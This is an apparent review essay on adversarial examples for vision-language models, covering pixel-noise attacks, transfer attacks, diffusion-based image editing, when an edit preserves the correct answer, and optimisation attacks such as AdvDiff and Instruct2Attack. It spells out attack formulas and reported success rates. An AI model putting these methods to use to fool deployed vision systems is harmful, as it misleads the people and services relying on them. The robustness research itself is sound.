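# Generative image editing as a source of adversarial examples for vision-language models

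## Vision-language models, adversarial examples and image editors

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. For years, researchers made such inputs mainly by adding faint noise to the pixels. Image editors that follow written commands offer another method. For example, an editor can add a second picture to a wall, or repaint the wall, without changing the correct answer to a question about the sofa. However, an edit sometimes does change the correct answer, and a model's accuracy may drop for reasons other than the content that the editor added.

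### How a VLM answers, and how its answers score

Most VLMs have three parts. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) describes a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors, a projection module that maps those vectors into the language model's word space, and a language model that writes an answer from the image vectors and the question. Qwen3-VL, an open family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team, follows this plan. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small two-layer network compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into a single visual token, which the language model processes much like a piece of a word. The model also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. The encoder accounts for only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four open models that Zini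 and colleagues attacked, but all the visual information passes through it.

A test item for such a model consists of an image, a question and a reference answer. With multiple-choice questions the score is usually the share answered correctly. Free-form answers are harder, because people word the same observation differently. For *VQA* (2015), an early and influential benchmark, the builders collected ten answers to each question from ten people and gave a model's answer the score

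min(n / 3, 1)

where n is the number of people who gave that same answer. The rule tolerates both "white" and "off-white". It also tolerates contradictions, as *Visual Question Answering* (2016) points out: if six people answer "yes" and four "no", either reply earns full marks. An item like that is useless for adversarial testing, since a model could reverse its answer after an edit and lose nothing.

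An adversarial edit therefore requires a valid item, one with a clear question and a single answer that the image supports. The target model (the model under test) must also have answered correctly on the clean image (the image before editing), because otherwise a wrong answer after the edit would not show that the edit caused the error.

### Bounded pixel noise

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x that a classifier labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r, by Euclidean length, that made the classifier output the wrong label for x + r. The search succeeded on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On the handwritten digits of the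 MNIST dataset, an adversarial distortion of 0.058 (root mean square, with pixel values from 0 to 1) raised one small network's error on its training images to 100%, while random noise of size 0.1 left it at 0%.

Later work mostly turned the problem around: fix a budget, then look for the most damaging change within it. The altered image x′ must satisfy

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ε is the budget and p sets how to measure the change. With p = ∞ the bound caps the change to each pixel value separately, so an attacker may alter every pixel a little. With p = 0 it caps the number of altered values, so an attacker may alter a few of them a lot.

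Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why a small budget goes so far. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by εmn. A photograph has many thousands of inputs, so shifts too small to see add up to a large one. Their fast gradient sign method applies the idea to a whole network in one step:

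x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss that training minimises, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple classifier's error rate rose to 99.9%, though people could still read the digits easily.

The bound ε limits how much an attacker can change an image, and it also stands in for a check on the label. If the change is too small to matter to a viewer, a picture of a seven can be assumed to still show a seven. A visible edit, such as adding a bicycle to the background of a photograph, exceeds any reasonable ε, so someone has to establish that the old answer still holds.

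Bounded noise also works on VLMs, more often when the attacker wants any wrong output (an untargeted attack) than when the attacker wants a particular one (a targeted attack). Zini and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and ran 50 gradient steps through the vision encoder alone. At ε = 0.05, the untargeted attack changed the meaning of the VLM's one-sentence description in 93% to 99.8% of cases, as judged by a separate language model. When the target was the description of another, randomly chosen photograph, success at the same budget ranged from 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% for Granite-Vision. I would not read the untargeted figures as error rates on questions, since a description can change while the answer to a specific question stays right. The largest budget in the experiment, 0.20, allows every pixel to shift by 51 out of 255 brightness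 levels, which is hard to call imperceptible.

### Access to the model, and transfer

Gradient steps require white-box access to the model's architecture and weights, which most commercial VLMs do not allow. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) divides black-box attacks into two groups. Query-based attacks query the target repeatedly and adjust the image based on its outputs. Transfer-based attacks build the image using a surrogate model that the attacker controls, then input the image to the target.

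Adversarial examples transfer between models because different models share many of their errors. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, observed that examples made for one model often affect another with a different architecture or different training data, as long as both learned the same task. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share that transfers ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the dataset.

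For VLMs, the usual surrogate is the vision encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses it to attack open models, some of which contain the same encoder, and closed ones such as GPT-5.4. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports that its method raised the success rate of attacks on image captioning by 15 points against Claude-3.5, to 67.71%, and by almost 9 points against GPT-4o, to 67.46%. The attack images were built on ALBEF, a small open model. Success was measured by a fall in the similarity that CLIP computes between image and caption, which is again a looser criterion than a wrong answer to a question.

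Image editing suits the black-box setting because it requires only the target model's answers, not its gradients. For example, someone can ask an editor to add a bicycle to an image and compare the model's answers before and after the edit.

### Diffusion

Most openly documented image editors rest on diffusion, a way of generating images by removing noise step by step. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, give the standard account. Take a clean image x₀ and degrade it over many steps, each of which shrinks the image values slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance βₜ. The steps combine into one formula, so that the noisy image at any step t is

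xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

In this formula, ε is random noise, not the attacker's budget. The factor ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t, and it falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. At ᾱₜ = 0.9, the image has a weight of 0.95 and the noise 0.32. At ᾱₜ = 0.01, the weights are 0.1 and 0.995, so almost nothing of the image remains.

Generation runs in the other direction. A neural network, the denoiser, receives xₜ and the step number t and predicts the noise. Training it is straightforward: the program added the noise itself, so it can compare the prediction with the truth. Rearranging the formula turns a noise prediction ε̂ into an estimate of the clean image:

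x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

This estimate is poor at high noise levels, so the sampler moves only part of the way towards it, to a slightly less noisy image xₜ₋₁. It then predicts again and repeats until the picture is clean. If it starts from pure noise, the picture is new. In text-driven models, the denoiser also receives an encoding of the prompt at every step, which steers the result towards images that match it.

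Adding and removing noise on full-resolution pixels takes a lot of computation, so many current systems work in a compressed latent space. An encoder reduces the image to a much smaller grid of numbers, the system adds and removes noise on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The compression loses some detail. Regions that nobody meant to edit also pass through the encoder and decoder, so they can change slightly, which is a problem when the question concerns small print or a thin line in a diagram.

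### Inversion, masks and written instructions

To edit an existing photograph, the sampler needs a starting point tied to it. Inversion finds one by running the sampling process backwards, from the photograph to a noise pattern that the model would turn back into roughly the same image. Generating from that pattern with a changed description, such as "a dog on a beach" instead of "a dog on a lawn", tends to keep the layout and replace the lawn. A cruder method adds noise to the photograph up to some intermediate step and denoises from there. Adding more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original.

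Inpainting confines the change to one region, which the user marks with a mask. The procedure in *ImageNet-E* keeps an animal and re-generates what surrounds it. At each step it takes the newly denoised background xᵇ and a copy xᵒ of the original photograph with a matching amount of noise, and joins them:

xₜ₋₁ = M ⊙ xᵒ + (1 − M) ⊙ xᵇ

The mask M equals 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Because the blending happens at every noise level, the model can fit the background to the animal's outline, which a simple cut-and-paste cannot do. Li and colleagues compared the two methods for resized animals using the Fréchet inception distance, a statistical distance between sets of images. Pasting scored 50.64 and blending scored 32.59, where a lower score means the sets are closer.

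An instruction-following editor takes the photograph and an edit instruction, such as "add a red umbrella beside the bench and keep everything else unchanged". The user doesn't have to supply a mask or describe the whole scene, which makes this the practical choice for producing thousands of test items. But it gives the weakest guarantee that the rest of the photograph will stay the same, because without a mask the model can regenerate the entire picture, and it may not follow the instruction to keep everything else unchanged.

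The documentation for two current editors, Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX.2, describes them as diffusion or flow models. A flow model is closely related to a diffusion model, but its network predicts the direction from noise towards an image instead of the noise itself. Google and OpenAI do not fully disclose how their editors work, so experimenters who use those editors cannot assume that the steps above apply and have to judge them by the images they produce.

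### From pixel noise to visible changes

Researchers had started to abandon limits on the size of pixel changes before instruction-following editors existed. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) argued that the norm of a pixel change is a poor measure of what people notice, and that defences trained on bounded noise fail against other kinds of change. They built two attacks. The first removes a photograph's colour and has a pretrained colourisation network repaint it, while an optimiser adjusts the network's colour hints until a classifier outputs a chosen wrong class. Hints from the original photograph preserve the colour of things that have only one plausible colour, such as a grey road, but let the colour of others, such as umbrellas, vary. The second attack transfers texture from a picture of the chosen class.

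The colour attack made the classifier ResNet-50 predict the chosen class in 99.78% of cases, and the texture attack did so in 97.99%. Colour-attack images made for ResNet-50 transferred to DenseNet-121 in 28.56% of cases, compared with 17.33% for a standard bounded-noise attack. Bhattad and colleagues also used both attacks to change a single word of a captioning model's caption to "dog".

In a test of whether the images looked natural, 598 online workers saw pairs of original and altered pictures for three seconds each and chose which was real. A score of 0.5 would mean that nobody could tell. The colour attack scored between 0.427 and 0.476 depending on its settings, and the texture attack between 0.406 and 0.433. These are good scores for such large changes, but they measure only realism. A picture can look real even if its correct label has changed, and the workers did not have to name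 what the pictures showed.

*ImageNet-E* brought diffusion into this line of work to find out which visible properties classifiers depend on. Li and colleagues took 4,352 animal photographs and applied eleven edits to each, changing the background or the animal's size, position or orientation, for 47,872 images in all. A more complex background lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 9.23 points on average, and shrinking the animal to 5% of the picture lowered it by 18.34 points. A ResNet-50 trained against bounded noise lost 18.99 points on average across the edits, compared with 15.72 for an ordinary ResNet-50, so resistance to invisible noise evidently does not bring resistance to visible edits.

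Li and colleagues also ran a placebo edit, a control that later studies would do well to copy. They added noise to the photographs and removed it again without steering the background towards anything, so the content was supposed to stay the same. ResNet-50 lost 1.97 points. They call the effect negligible next to that of the real edits, which seems fair for most of their classifiers but less convincing for CLIP used without further training. CLIP lost 4.88 points to the placebo and 20.09 to a random new background, so about a quarter of the apparent background effect could come from the editing itself. The same problem could well affect VLMs, since many take their vision encoder from CLIP.

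More recent attacks optimise inside the diffusion process, and more recent benchmarks use an image editor to add distractors, which are objects, figures or text irrelevant to the answer. Both apply to VLMs, where masking the main subject is no longer enough to keep the correct answer unchanged. Masking the dog in an ImageNet picture preserves its label, but a question to a VLM can concern anything in the picture, such as the number of people standing behind the dog, and the editor can still change those people.

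## When an edit leaves the answer unchanged

Since a question can concern anything in the picture, answer preservation has to be a property of the picture and the question together. Let A(I, q) be the set of answers that a careful viewer would accept for question q after studying image I. The viewer can zoom in and take as long as necessary, but has only this picture to go on. Different wordings of one answer, such as "2" and "two", count as the same member of the set. An edit that turns I into I′ preserves the answer a if

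A(I′, q) = A(I, q) = {a}

The clean image must support a and nothing else, which makes the original item valid, and the edited image must support exactly the same answer. The edit is adversarial for a model f if it preserves the answer and, in addition,

f(I, q) = a but f(I′, q) ≠ a

The preservation condition doesn't involve the model, and someone has to check it by looking at the picture. A script can check the model's two answers by comparing strings, so it is easier to search only for edits that change the model's answer. Such a search will find many edits, including some that made the new answer correct.

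An edit can fail to preserve the answer in three ways. The answer may change, so that A(I′, q) = {b}, and a model that correctly answers b is marked wrong. A second answer may become defensible, so that A(I′, q) = {a, b}, and the score depends on which of two reasonable readings the model picks. Or the edit may hide the evidence and leave A(I′, q) empty. The correct reply is then that the picture doesn't show the answer, but a model that has to choose from a list can only guess.

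Ambiguity is easy to overlook because the original evidence is still in the picture. *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies VLMs that receive irrelevant images alongside the relevant one, guards against ambiguity when selecting distractors. It first excludes any candidate image that could legitimately answer the target question, then vets the rest. The same rule applies to an object that an editor adds to a single picture, which is a valid distractor only if it cannot answer the question.

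### Pixel similarity

Suppose a photograph of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels shows a bus on route 38. Changing the 3 to an 8 within a patch of 20 × 30 pixels alters at most 0.06% of the pixels, but the answer to "Which route is this bus on?" changes from 38 to 88. Replacing the street behind the bus with a beach may alter most of the pixels, but the answer stays 38. Shifting the whole photograph sideways by two pixels alters almost every pixel value without changing any answer of practical interest. A small pixel difference is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving the answer.

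Averaging the difference over the image makes the altered digit even harder to detect, because the change is spread over a million pixels. A tight cap on how much each pixel can change, as in attacks with bounded noise, rules out the altered digit because the new strokes turn light pixels dark. But the cap also rules out every visible distractor.

### Three mugs on a table

A photograph shows three mugs in a row on a table, in front of a bare wall. An editor could add a plate next to the mugs, a fourth mug at the right-hand end of the row, or a poster of a mug on the wall. Whether each edit preserves the answer depends on the question.

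| Question | Clean image | Plate | Fourth mug | Poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a mug on the table? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| How many mugs are on the table? | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| How many mugs are in the picture? | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| How many objects are on the table? | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Is there anything on the wall? | no | no | no | yes |

Each edit is safe for some of the five questions but not for others. The poster is a good distractor if the question is how many mugs are on the table, because the printed mug isn't on the table. If the question is how many mugs are in the picture, the poster makes the answer ambiguous, because some careful viewers would count the printed mug and others wouldn't.

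An edit can also leave a multiple-choice question with no correct option. If the question is how many mugs are on the table and the options are 2, 3 and 5, adding a fourth mug makes every option wrong. A model that picks 5 is then no more wrong than one that picks 3, but only 3, the original answer, is scored as correct.

The effect of adding an object can also depend on its position. If the question is about the colour of the leftmost mug, adding a mug at the right-hand end doesn't change the answer, but a mug added at the left-hand end becomes the leftmost, so the answer is now its colour. If both mugs are the same blue, the definition counts the edit as answer-preserving even though the answer now concerns a different mug. That seems acceptable for scoring, because "blue" is still the only correct reply, but it would spoil an experiment on which part of the picture the model relies on.

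The plate can also affect the answer by covering another object. If it completely hides one of the three mugs, the correct count is two, because A depends on the picture, not on the room where it was taken. If a handle is still visible, the viewer can infer the third mug. If only a bit of glazed rim is visible, the hidden object might be a mug or a bowl, and both "2" and "3" are defensible. If the question is what is printed on the middle mug, a plate covering the print makes the question unanswerable. The same instruction, "add a plate to the table", could produce any of these results, so checking whether the answer has changed requires looking at the edited picture.

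### The street lamp and the sculpture

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a real case of the same problem in their work on *VICO*, a method that trains a VLM on pictures that a second model edits to make them easier or harder. One photograph comes with the question "Where is the street lamp in relation to the sculpture?" and the answer "left of". When Nano Banana, one of Google's image editors, edited the photograph with no part of it protected, the answer changed to "right of".

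A new reference answer would not repair this item, because the question presupposes one street lamp and one sculpture, while the edited picture contains several lamps and several objects that could pass for a sculpture. With two of each, there are four pairs to compare, and a single pair that disagrees with the others is enough to make both answers defensible. The item would have failed even if the original lamp and sculpture had stayed where they were. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by protecting the objects that the answer depends on and rejecting additions that make the answer ambiguous.

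They present the lamp as an illustration and give no figure for how often free editing breaks an item. After one round of training, their model's average benchmark score was 66.8 with clean data and 66.0 with failed edits in 20% of the data. Training can average out that much noise, but in an adversarial test every broken item can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. If 20% of the edited items had the wrong reference answer, a model that answered every item correctly would lose 20 points.

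### Edits that should change or remove the answer

Some benchmark builders edit images to change the answer. *VFaith* (2025) tests whether VLMs reason from the picture or from memory, using 644 items and an edited counterpart of each. Its builders checked by hand that the original answer was no longer correct for the edited picture and that another listed option was. In the notation above, A(I, q) = {a} and A(I′, q) = {b}, with both a and b on the list. This is hard to arrange because an answer often rests on several visual cues, and *VFaith* notes that editing only some of them can produce an ambiguous item. For example, an edit might remove the snow from a winter street but leave everyone in heavy coats.

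Answer-changing and answer-preserving edits expose opposite faults. A model that ignored the picture and answered from the question alone would look perfectly robust to answer-preserving edits, but it would fail the edited half of every *VFaith* pair whose original it had answered correctly. A model that reacted to any change in the picture would show the reverse pattern. High accuracy under distractors is therefore a good sign only if the model also changes its answer when it should.

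Other edits aim to leave no answer. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressLM*, study whether a VLM can judge how far a robot has got with a task. The model receives a demonstration of the whole task, as a series of frames or written steps, and one picture taken partway through it. It has to give a progress score between 0% and 100%, or "N/A" if the picture and the demonstration don't match. To create mismatches, the researchers had a large VLM look at the picture and the current step of the task and choose one of three strategies:

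- change the colour of an important object, for example from a red apple to a green one;
- replace the object, for example an egg with an orange;
- hide or remove the object.

The VLM then wrote an edit instruction of at most 20 words, and Qwen-Image-Edit carried it out. Human annotators kept only the 23.5% of edited pictures that looked natural and clearly violated the step. Most of the 14 models in the study still gave a progress score for unanswerable cases. InternVL-3.5-38B was fairly good at spotting them, but with direct prediction it also answered "N/A" on 38.3% of answerable cases, so much of its apparent skill came from answering "N/A" too often.

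This design deliberately removes the key object. In an adversarial benchmark, the same edit would be a mistake because the reference answer would still be the old score, so a model that correctly replied "N/A" would count as fooled.

The colour changes also raise a doubt about *ProgressLM*. Suppose the demonstration shows a robot putting a red apple into a bowl, and the edited picture shows it halfway through the task with a green one. It is unclear whether the answer should be "N/A" or 50%. Under the prompt for written demonstrations, the model should answer "N/A" when the target object is wrong. For demonstrations in frames, it should do so only when it "really cannot match" the picture to any frame, and a careful viewer could easily match the green apple to one. Zhang and colleagues asked their annotators whether the edit violated the written step, which is slightly different from asking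 whether a score was still defensible. Some of the scores counted as failures may therefore be reasonable answers.

### When the model's own evidence disappears

A harder test for the definition comes from edits that remove the very thing a model gave as its reason. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, call their method explanation-driven counterfactual testing. It runs as follows:

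1. The model answers a question about a picture and then explains its answer.
2. A language model extracts the visual details that the explanation cites, such as "oval shape of the ball".
3. An image editor changes or removes one of those details and tries to leave the rest alone.
4. An automatic check compares the two pictures and rejects edits that missed the target or spilled over too far.
5. The model answers and explains again, and a language model judges both replies.

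The judge scores the new answer 1 if it fits the edit and 0 if it doesn't, and scores the new explanation 1 if it relies only on things still in the image and 0 if it doesn't. The score for the edit is the product of the two, so the model has to get both right.

Ding and colleagues don't expect every edit to change the model's answer. In their example, a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. With the headlights removed, the object is still plainly a car, so the answer may stay the same as long as the new explanation no longer mentions headlights. They call a cited detail necessary if changing it leaves the original answer unsupported, and the remaining details sufficient if they still support that answer.

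The definition of answer preservation gives the same result without using the explanation. A(I′, q) depends on what the edited picture supports, and removing the headlights leaves it at {car}. If the model now answers "boat", the edit was adversarial, even though it removed the evidence the model had cited. If the model still answers "car" and still cites the headlights, its answer is right but its explanation is wrong, so the two need separate scores. In one of the study's examples, the editor replaced a rugby ball on a kicking tee with a round football, and the model still answered "rugby" and described the ball as oval. It is debatable whether the tee and the rest of the scene still support "rugby", but the ball is clearly not oval, and the false explanation alone brings the product to 0.

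The number of cues an edit removes is a poor guide to whether the answer survives, because some cues are decisive by themselves. In another example, the question is which decade a street photograph was taken in, and the editor replaces the 1950s cars with cars from the late 1990s. The picture can no longer be from the 1950s, however old the buildings look, whereas a missing headlight would not rule out any decade. Edits that each preserve the answer may also fail to preserve it together. If a flag and a shop sign each identify the country, an editor can remove either one and leave the answer intact, but removing both may leave no answer. When a picture goes through several edits, as in this study's runs with two changes per picture, someone has to check the final picture, not just each step against the original.

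The benchmark has 300 image-question pairs, with 160 from OK-VQA (general knowledge), 80 from DriveLM (driving) and 60 from 3DSRBench (spatial relations). Of the six VLMs tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest combined score, 0.60, and the other five scored between 0.44 and 0.57. After a single edit, the models' answers fitted the edited image in 58% to 71% of cases, and their explanations fitted it in 46% to 62%. So models sometimes gave a suitable answer but still cited something that the editor had removed. These figures can't serve as a rate of adversarial errors because they combine edits that should change the answer with edits that shouldn't.

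The judge doesn't see the images, which is a weakness when it has to recognise valid invariance. It reads only the question, both answers, both explanations and the edit instructions, and it is prompted to assume that the editor carried out every instruction. It therefore has to infer whether the tyres and the windscreen are still enough to identify the car. The result also depends on which language model extracts the details and judges the answers. Replacing Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.2 for both tasks lowered the combined score of Gemini 2.5 Flash from about 0.60 to about 0.54, while changing the image editor moved it by only 0.01.

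The automatic image check (step 4) is no substitute, because it measures where the pixels changed, not what they mean. An edit passes if it changes more than 10% of the pixels in the target region and fewer than 30% of those outside it. The altered digit on the bus takes up far less than 30% of the area outside the target region, so the second threshold allows it.

Two human annotators examined a sample of 128 edits. One could score the model's replies for 100 edits and the other for 112. The remaining cases were invalid, impossible to assess or incomplete. The annotators agreed on 88 of the 100 edits that both could score, and the automatic judge matched their shared verdict on 83 of those 88. This good agreement suggests that the judge's lack of access to the picture had a limited effect on its accuracy for edits of this sort. But the annotators disagreed in 17 of the 128 cases on whether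 the edit itself was valid. The "careful viewer" in the definition is an idealisation, and two real viewers will sometimes give different sets A(I′, q) for the same picture.

### False text in the image

Written words are the most disputed kind of distractor, since a word in a picture can contradict what the picture shows. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) overlaid photographs with the name of a class the main object doesn't belong to, and kept the original reference answer. A photograph of a bird might carry the word "vehicle". The argument for keeping the answer is that the word doesn't change the object. The bird is as visible as before, so a model that answers "vehicle" has used the wrong evidence.

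The objection is that the word is evidence too. People rely on captions, labels and signs, usually with good reason, and so does any useful VLM. A false label conflicts with the rest of the image, so the test measures which of the two the model relies on. That is worth measuring, particularly if an attacker could put up a misleading sign, but it is a different ability from ignoring something irrelevant. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by requiring every distractor to be factually correct as well as irrelevant to the question. A model's new errors can then be attributed to poor selection of evidence with more confidence than if the image contained conflicting evidence.

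The definition settles many of these cases. False text can leave the answer unchanged if the viewer can see that it is false, but not if the text is the only source. The picture of the bird is better evidence than the text, so A stays at {bird}. Now suppose the question is who painted the picture in a photograph of a gallery, and the editor changes the name on the label. A viewer who doesn't recognise the painting has only the label to go on, so the correct answer is now the new name. In a geometry diagram, adding a label that gives an angle as 50° where an existing label gives 40° introduces a contradiction, and the problem may have no solution.

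Bae and colleagues seem to have recognised the difference. They added unnecessary sentences to the wording of mathematics problems but kept them consistent with the diagram, and they placed unrelated handwritten expressions around the figure in the diagram itself. The text inside images lowered accuracy without making the models reason at much greater length, and this pattern was clearer for the handwritten expressions than for the wrong class names on photographs. Text evidently doesn't have to contradict the picture to lower accuracy, although the two tasks differ too much to compare false and irrelevant text directly.

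Truth alone doesn't make a distractor safe, either. A second triangle with correctly labelled angles contains no false statement, but it can make "the angle at B" ambiguous, just as the extra lamps did for the sculpture. Truth also isn't strictly necessary, since a poster with the wrong distance to Paris doesn't affect the number of mugs on a table. A distractor leaves the answer unchanged mainly because it is irrelevant to the question, but requiring it to be true is a sensible precaution because annotators can misjudge relevance. Sun and colleagues also allow a distractor to point towards a plausible wrong answer. This makes the test harder for the model, but it also makes the annotators' job harder, because the more plausible the wrong answer is, the more likely it is that some careful viewer would accept it.

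## Adversarial edits found by optimisation inside the diffusion process

Someone who asks an image editor for a distractor has to guess what will mislead the model. Optimisation instead uses feedback from a model to steer the diffusion process until that model misclassifies the resulting picture. Researchers developed this approach on image classifiers, where the edit must preserve the image's class label, and then extended it to VLMs, where the edit must preserve more than a label.

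### The common objective

Let x be the source image, y its correct label and f the target model. A diffusion model G turns some adjustable quantity u into an output image G(u). The attack looks for the u that maximises

J(f(G(u)), y) − λ · D(G(u), x)

J is the target model's loss on the correct label, which grows as the model gives that label less probability. D measures how far the output has moved from the source, and λ controls how strongly that distance is penalised. A targeted attack replaces J with the log-probability of a chosen wrong label y′.

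The methods differ mainly in their choice of u, which can be the latent code from which sampling starts, the text embedding (the vectors that encode the prompt), or a change to the denoising steps themselves. The adversarial gradient always starts at the classifier and gives the direction in which to change the image to increase J. The attack can pass that gradient back through all the denoising steps to u, which takes a lot of memory, or add it directly to the partly denoised image at each step. Either way, the denoising that follows tends to make the change look natural.

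Nothing in the objective checks whether y is still correct for G(u). The only safeguard is D, which compares two pictures without using any question about them.

### AdvDiff

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, start from random noise, not from a photograph. A diffusion model generates an image of a requested class, such as a mushroom, while a classifier's gradient pulls the sample towards a different label y′. After each ordinary denoising step, which yields xₜ₋₁, the method adds

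s · σₜ² · ∇ log p_f(y′ | xₜ₋₁)

Here p_f(y′ | xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label, σₜ² is the noise variance in that step, and s sets the strength of the push.

The form of this term comes from Bayes' theorem. An ordinary denoising step draws the next image from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σₜ². To draw only images that the classifier would label y′, we multiply that distribution by p_f(y′ | x). Near μ, the logarithm of p_f is roughly linear, with gradient g. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean but keeps its variance, so the adversarial step is an ordinary step with the mean shifted slightly to μ + σₜ²g.

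Early in the process the image is mostly noise, so a classifier trained on clean photographs provides little useful guidance. The second guidance term therefore uses the finished image x₀. After a complete run, the method computes the gradient of log p_f(y′ | x₀) and uses it to shift the starting noise for another run. Both terms require white-box access to the classifier, but neither requires retraining the diffusion model.

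On ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded against ResNet-50 in 99.8% of cases. The Fréchet inception distance (FID, lower is better) rose from 12.3 for the unmodified generator to 16.2. The attack transferred less well to other models, succeeding in 20.5% of cases against ResNet-152 and 17.8% against the transformer ViT-B. An untargeted version, which pushes away from the correct label, raised these transfer rates to 52.0% and 36.0%, but the FID worsened to 22.8.

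A weakness of the Bayesian argument is that the generator can also be wrong. The method searches for images that the generator produced under the label "mushroom" and that the classifier labels as something else. Such an image may show a mushroom that the classifier mislabels, or it may show something else that the classifier labels correctly. If the generator draws the wrong thing in 1% of its images and the classifier mislabels 1% of the rest, about half of all disagreements come from the generator's errors. Guidance towards y′ changes these proportions, but nothing in the formula favours the classifier's errors over the generator's.

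Dai and colleagues call this problem flipped labels, and they ran a small human study of it on MNIST digits. Twenty people looked at five images per digit from AdvDiff and five from U-GAN, an older attack based on a generative adversarial network, which makes an image from a random code in a single pass. They marked a flipped label in 102 of 1,000 judgements for AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 for U-GAN. AdvDiff did much better, but about a tenth of the judgements still went against the label that its success rate assumes is correct. The 102 marks could mean that all 20 people rejected the same five of the 50 images, or that about two people rejected each image. The totals don't distinguish these cases, which would affect a benchmark differently.

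For ImageNet, Dai and colleagues rely on image-quality statistics. One of these, precision, fell only from 0.94 to 0.90, which suggests that few images became unrealistic but doesn't show that a person would still recognise the requested class in them. They themselves observe that AdvDiff tends to combine features of the requested and target classes.

The 99.8% also isn't strictly a rate of adversarial edits, because there was no clean image for the classifier to get right first. The natural substitute would be the image that the generator makes from the same noise without guidance. In the transfer tests, BEiT, another transformer, misclassified 78.8% of the targeted images, over four times the rate for ViT-B. Without BEiT's error rate on unguided images from the same generator, one can't tell how many of its errors are due to the attack.

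### Instruct2Attack

The same year, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Instruct2Attack*, brought in both a source photograph and a written instruction. They used InstructPix2Pix, an early instruction-following editor, and left its weights alone. Such an editor predicts noise three times at each step: with no conditions, with the photograph only, and with the photograph and the instruction. Write these predictions as ε₀, ε_I and ε_IL. An ordinary edit combines them using fixed weights s_I and s_T. Instruct2Attack inserts two adjustable arrays, α and β:

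ε₀ + s_I · α ⊙ (ε_I − ε₀) + s_T · β ⊙ (ε_IL − ε_I)

The first difference pulls the result towards the photograph and the second towards the instruction. The arrays α and β are the same size as the latent image, and each entry lies between 0 and 1, so the attack can weaken either pull separately at every point. With all entries at 1, the output is an ordinary edit. The optimiser adjusts α and β to increase the classifier's loss, which requires white-box access.

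Liu and colleagues measure the distance D with LPIPS, which compares the features that a pretrained network computes for two images. The penalty is zero up to a limit of 0.3 and grows linearly beyond it. Ordinary edits have an average LPIPS distance of 0.29 from their sources, so the limit allows about as much change as an ordinary edit makes.

Four of the instructions were the same for every photograph: make it night, make it snow, turn it into a sketch, and turn it into a vintage photo. GPT-4 wrote a fifth for each image from an automatic caption, using a prompt that told it not to change the object's category. For a photograph of a baby's crib, it suggested adding a teddy bear. The crib would still be in the edited image, but ImageNet also has a class for teddy bears. A classifier that answered "teddy bear" would be naming a visible object, and the single-label score would count the answer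 as an error.

On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack lowered the accuracy of Swin-L, a large transformer, from 85.06% to 8.40%. It lowered the accuracy of a Swin-L trained to resist bounded noise from 78.92% to 4.98%, although that model's accuracy was 59.56% under AutoAttack, a standard set of bounded-noise attacks. On 3,650 scene photographs from the Places365 dataset, the attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 53.70% to 0.61%.

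It would be natural to conclude that snow and darkness confuse classifiers. Liu and colleagues lean that way, and suggest that the failures reflect combinations that are rare in the training data, such as objects at night or in snow. Their own control experiment points elsewhere. They ran the snow instruction on 500 photographs with and without the search over α and β, and measured accuracy in percent:

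| Images | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.4 | 84.0 | 82.4 |
| Ordinary snow edit | 71.6 | 81.4 | 82.4 |
| Search over β only | 30.4 | 51.6 | 54.2 |
| Search over α only | 25.4 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
| Search over both | 2.0 | 13.4 | 8.8 |

Ordinary snow did not reduce Swin-L's accuracy and reduced ResNet-50's by less than six points. Optimisation caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy, and optimising α, which controls how closely the result follows the photograph, contributed more than optimising β. Lowering α in a region gives the editor more freedom to redraw it, including any part of the labelled object there. Within the LPIPS limit, the attack therefore gains most by loosening the constraint that keeps the label correct.

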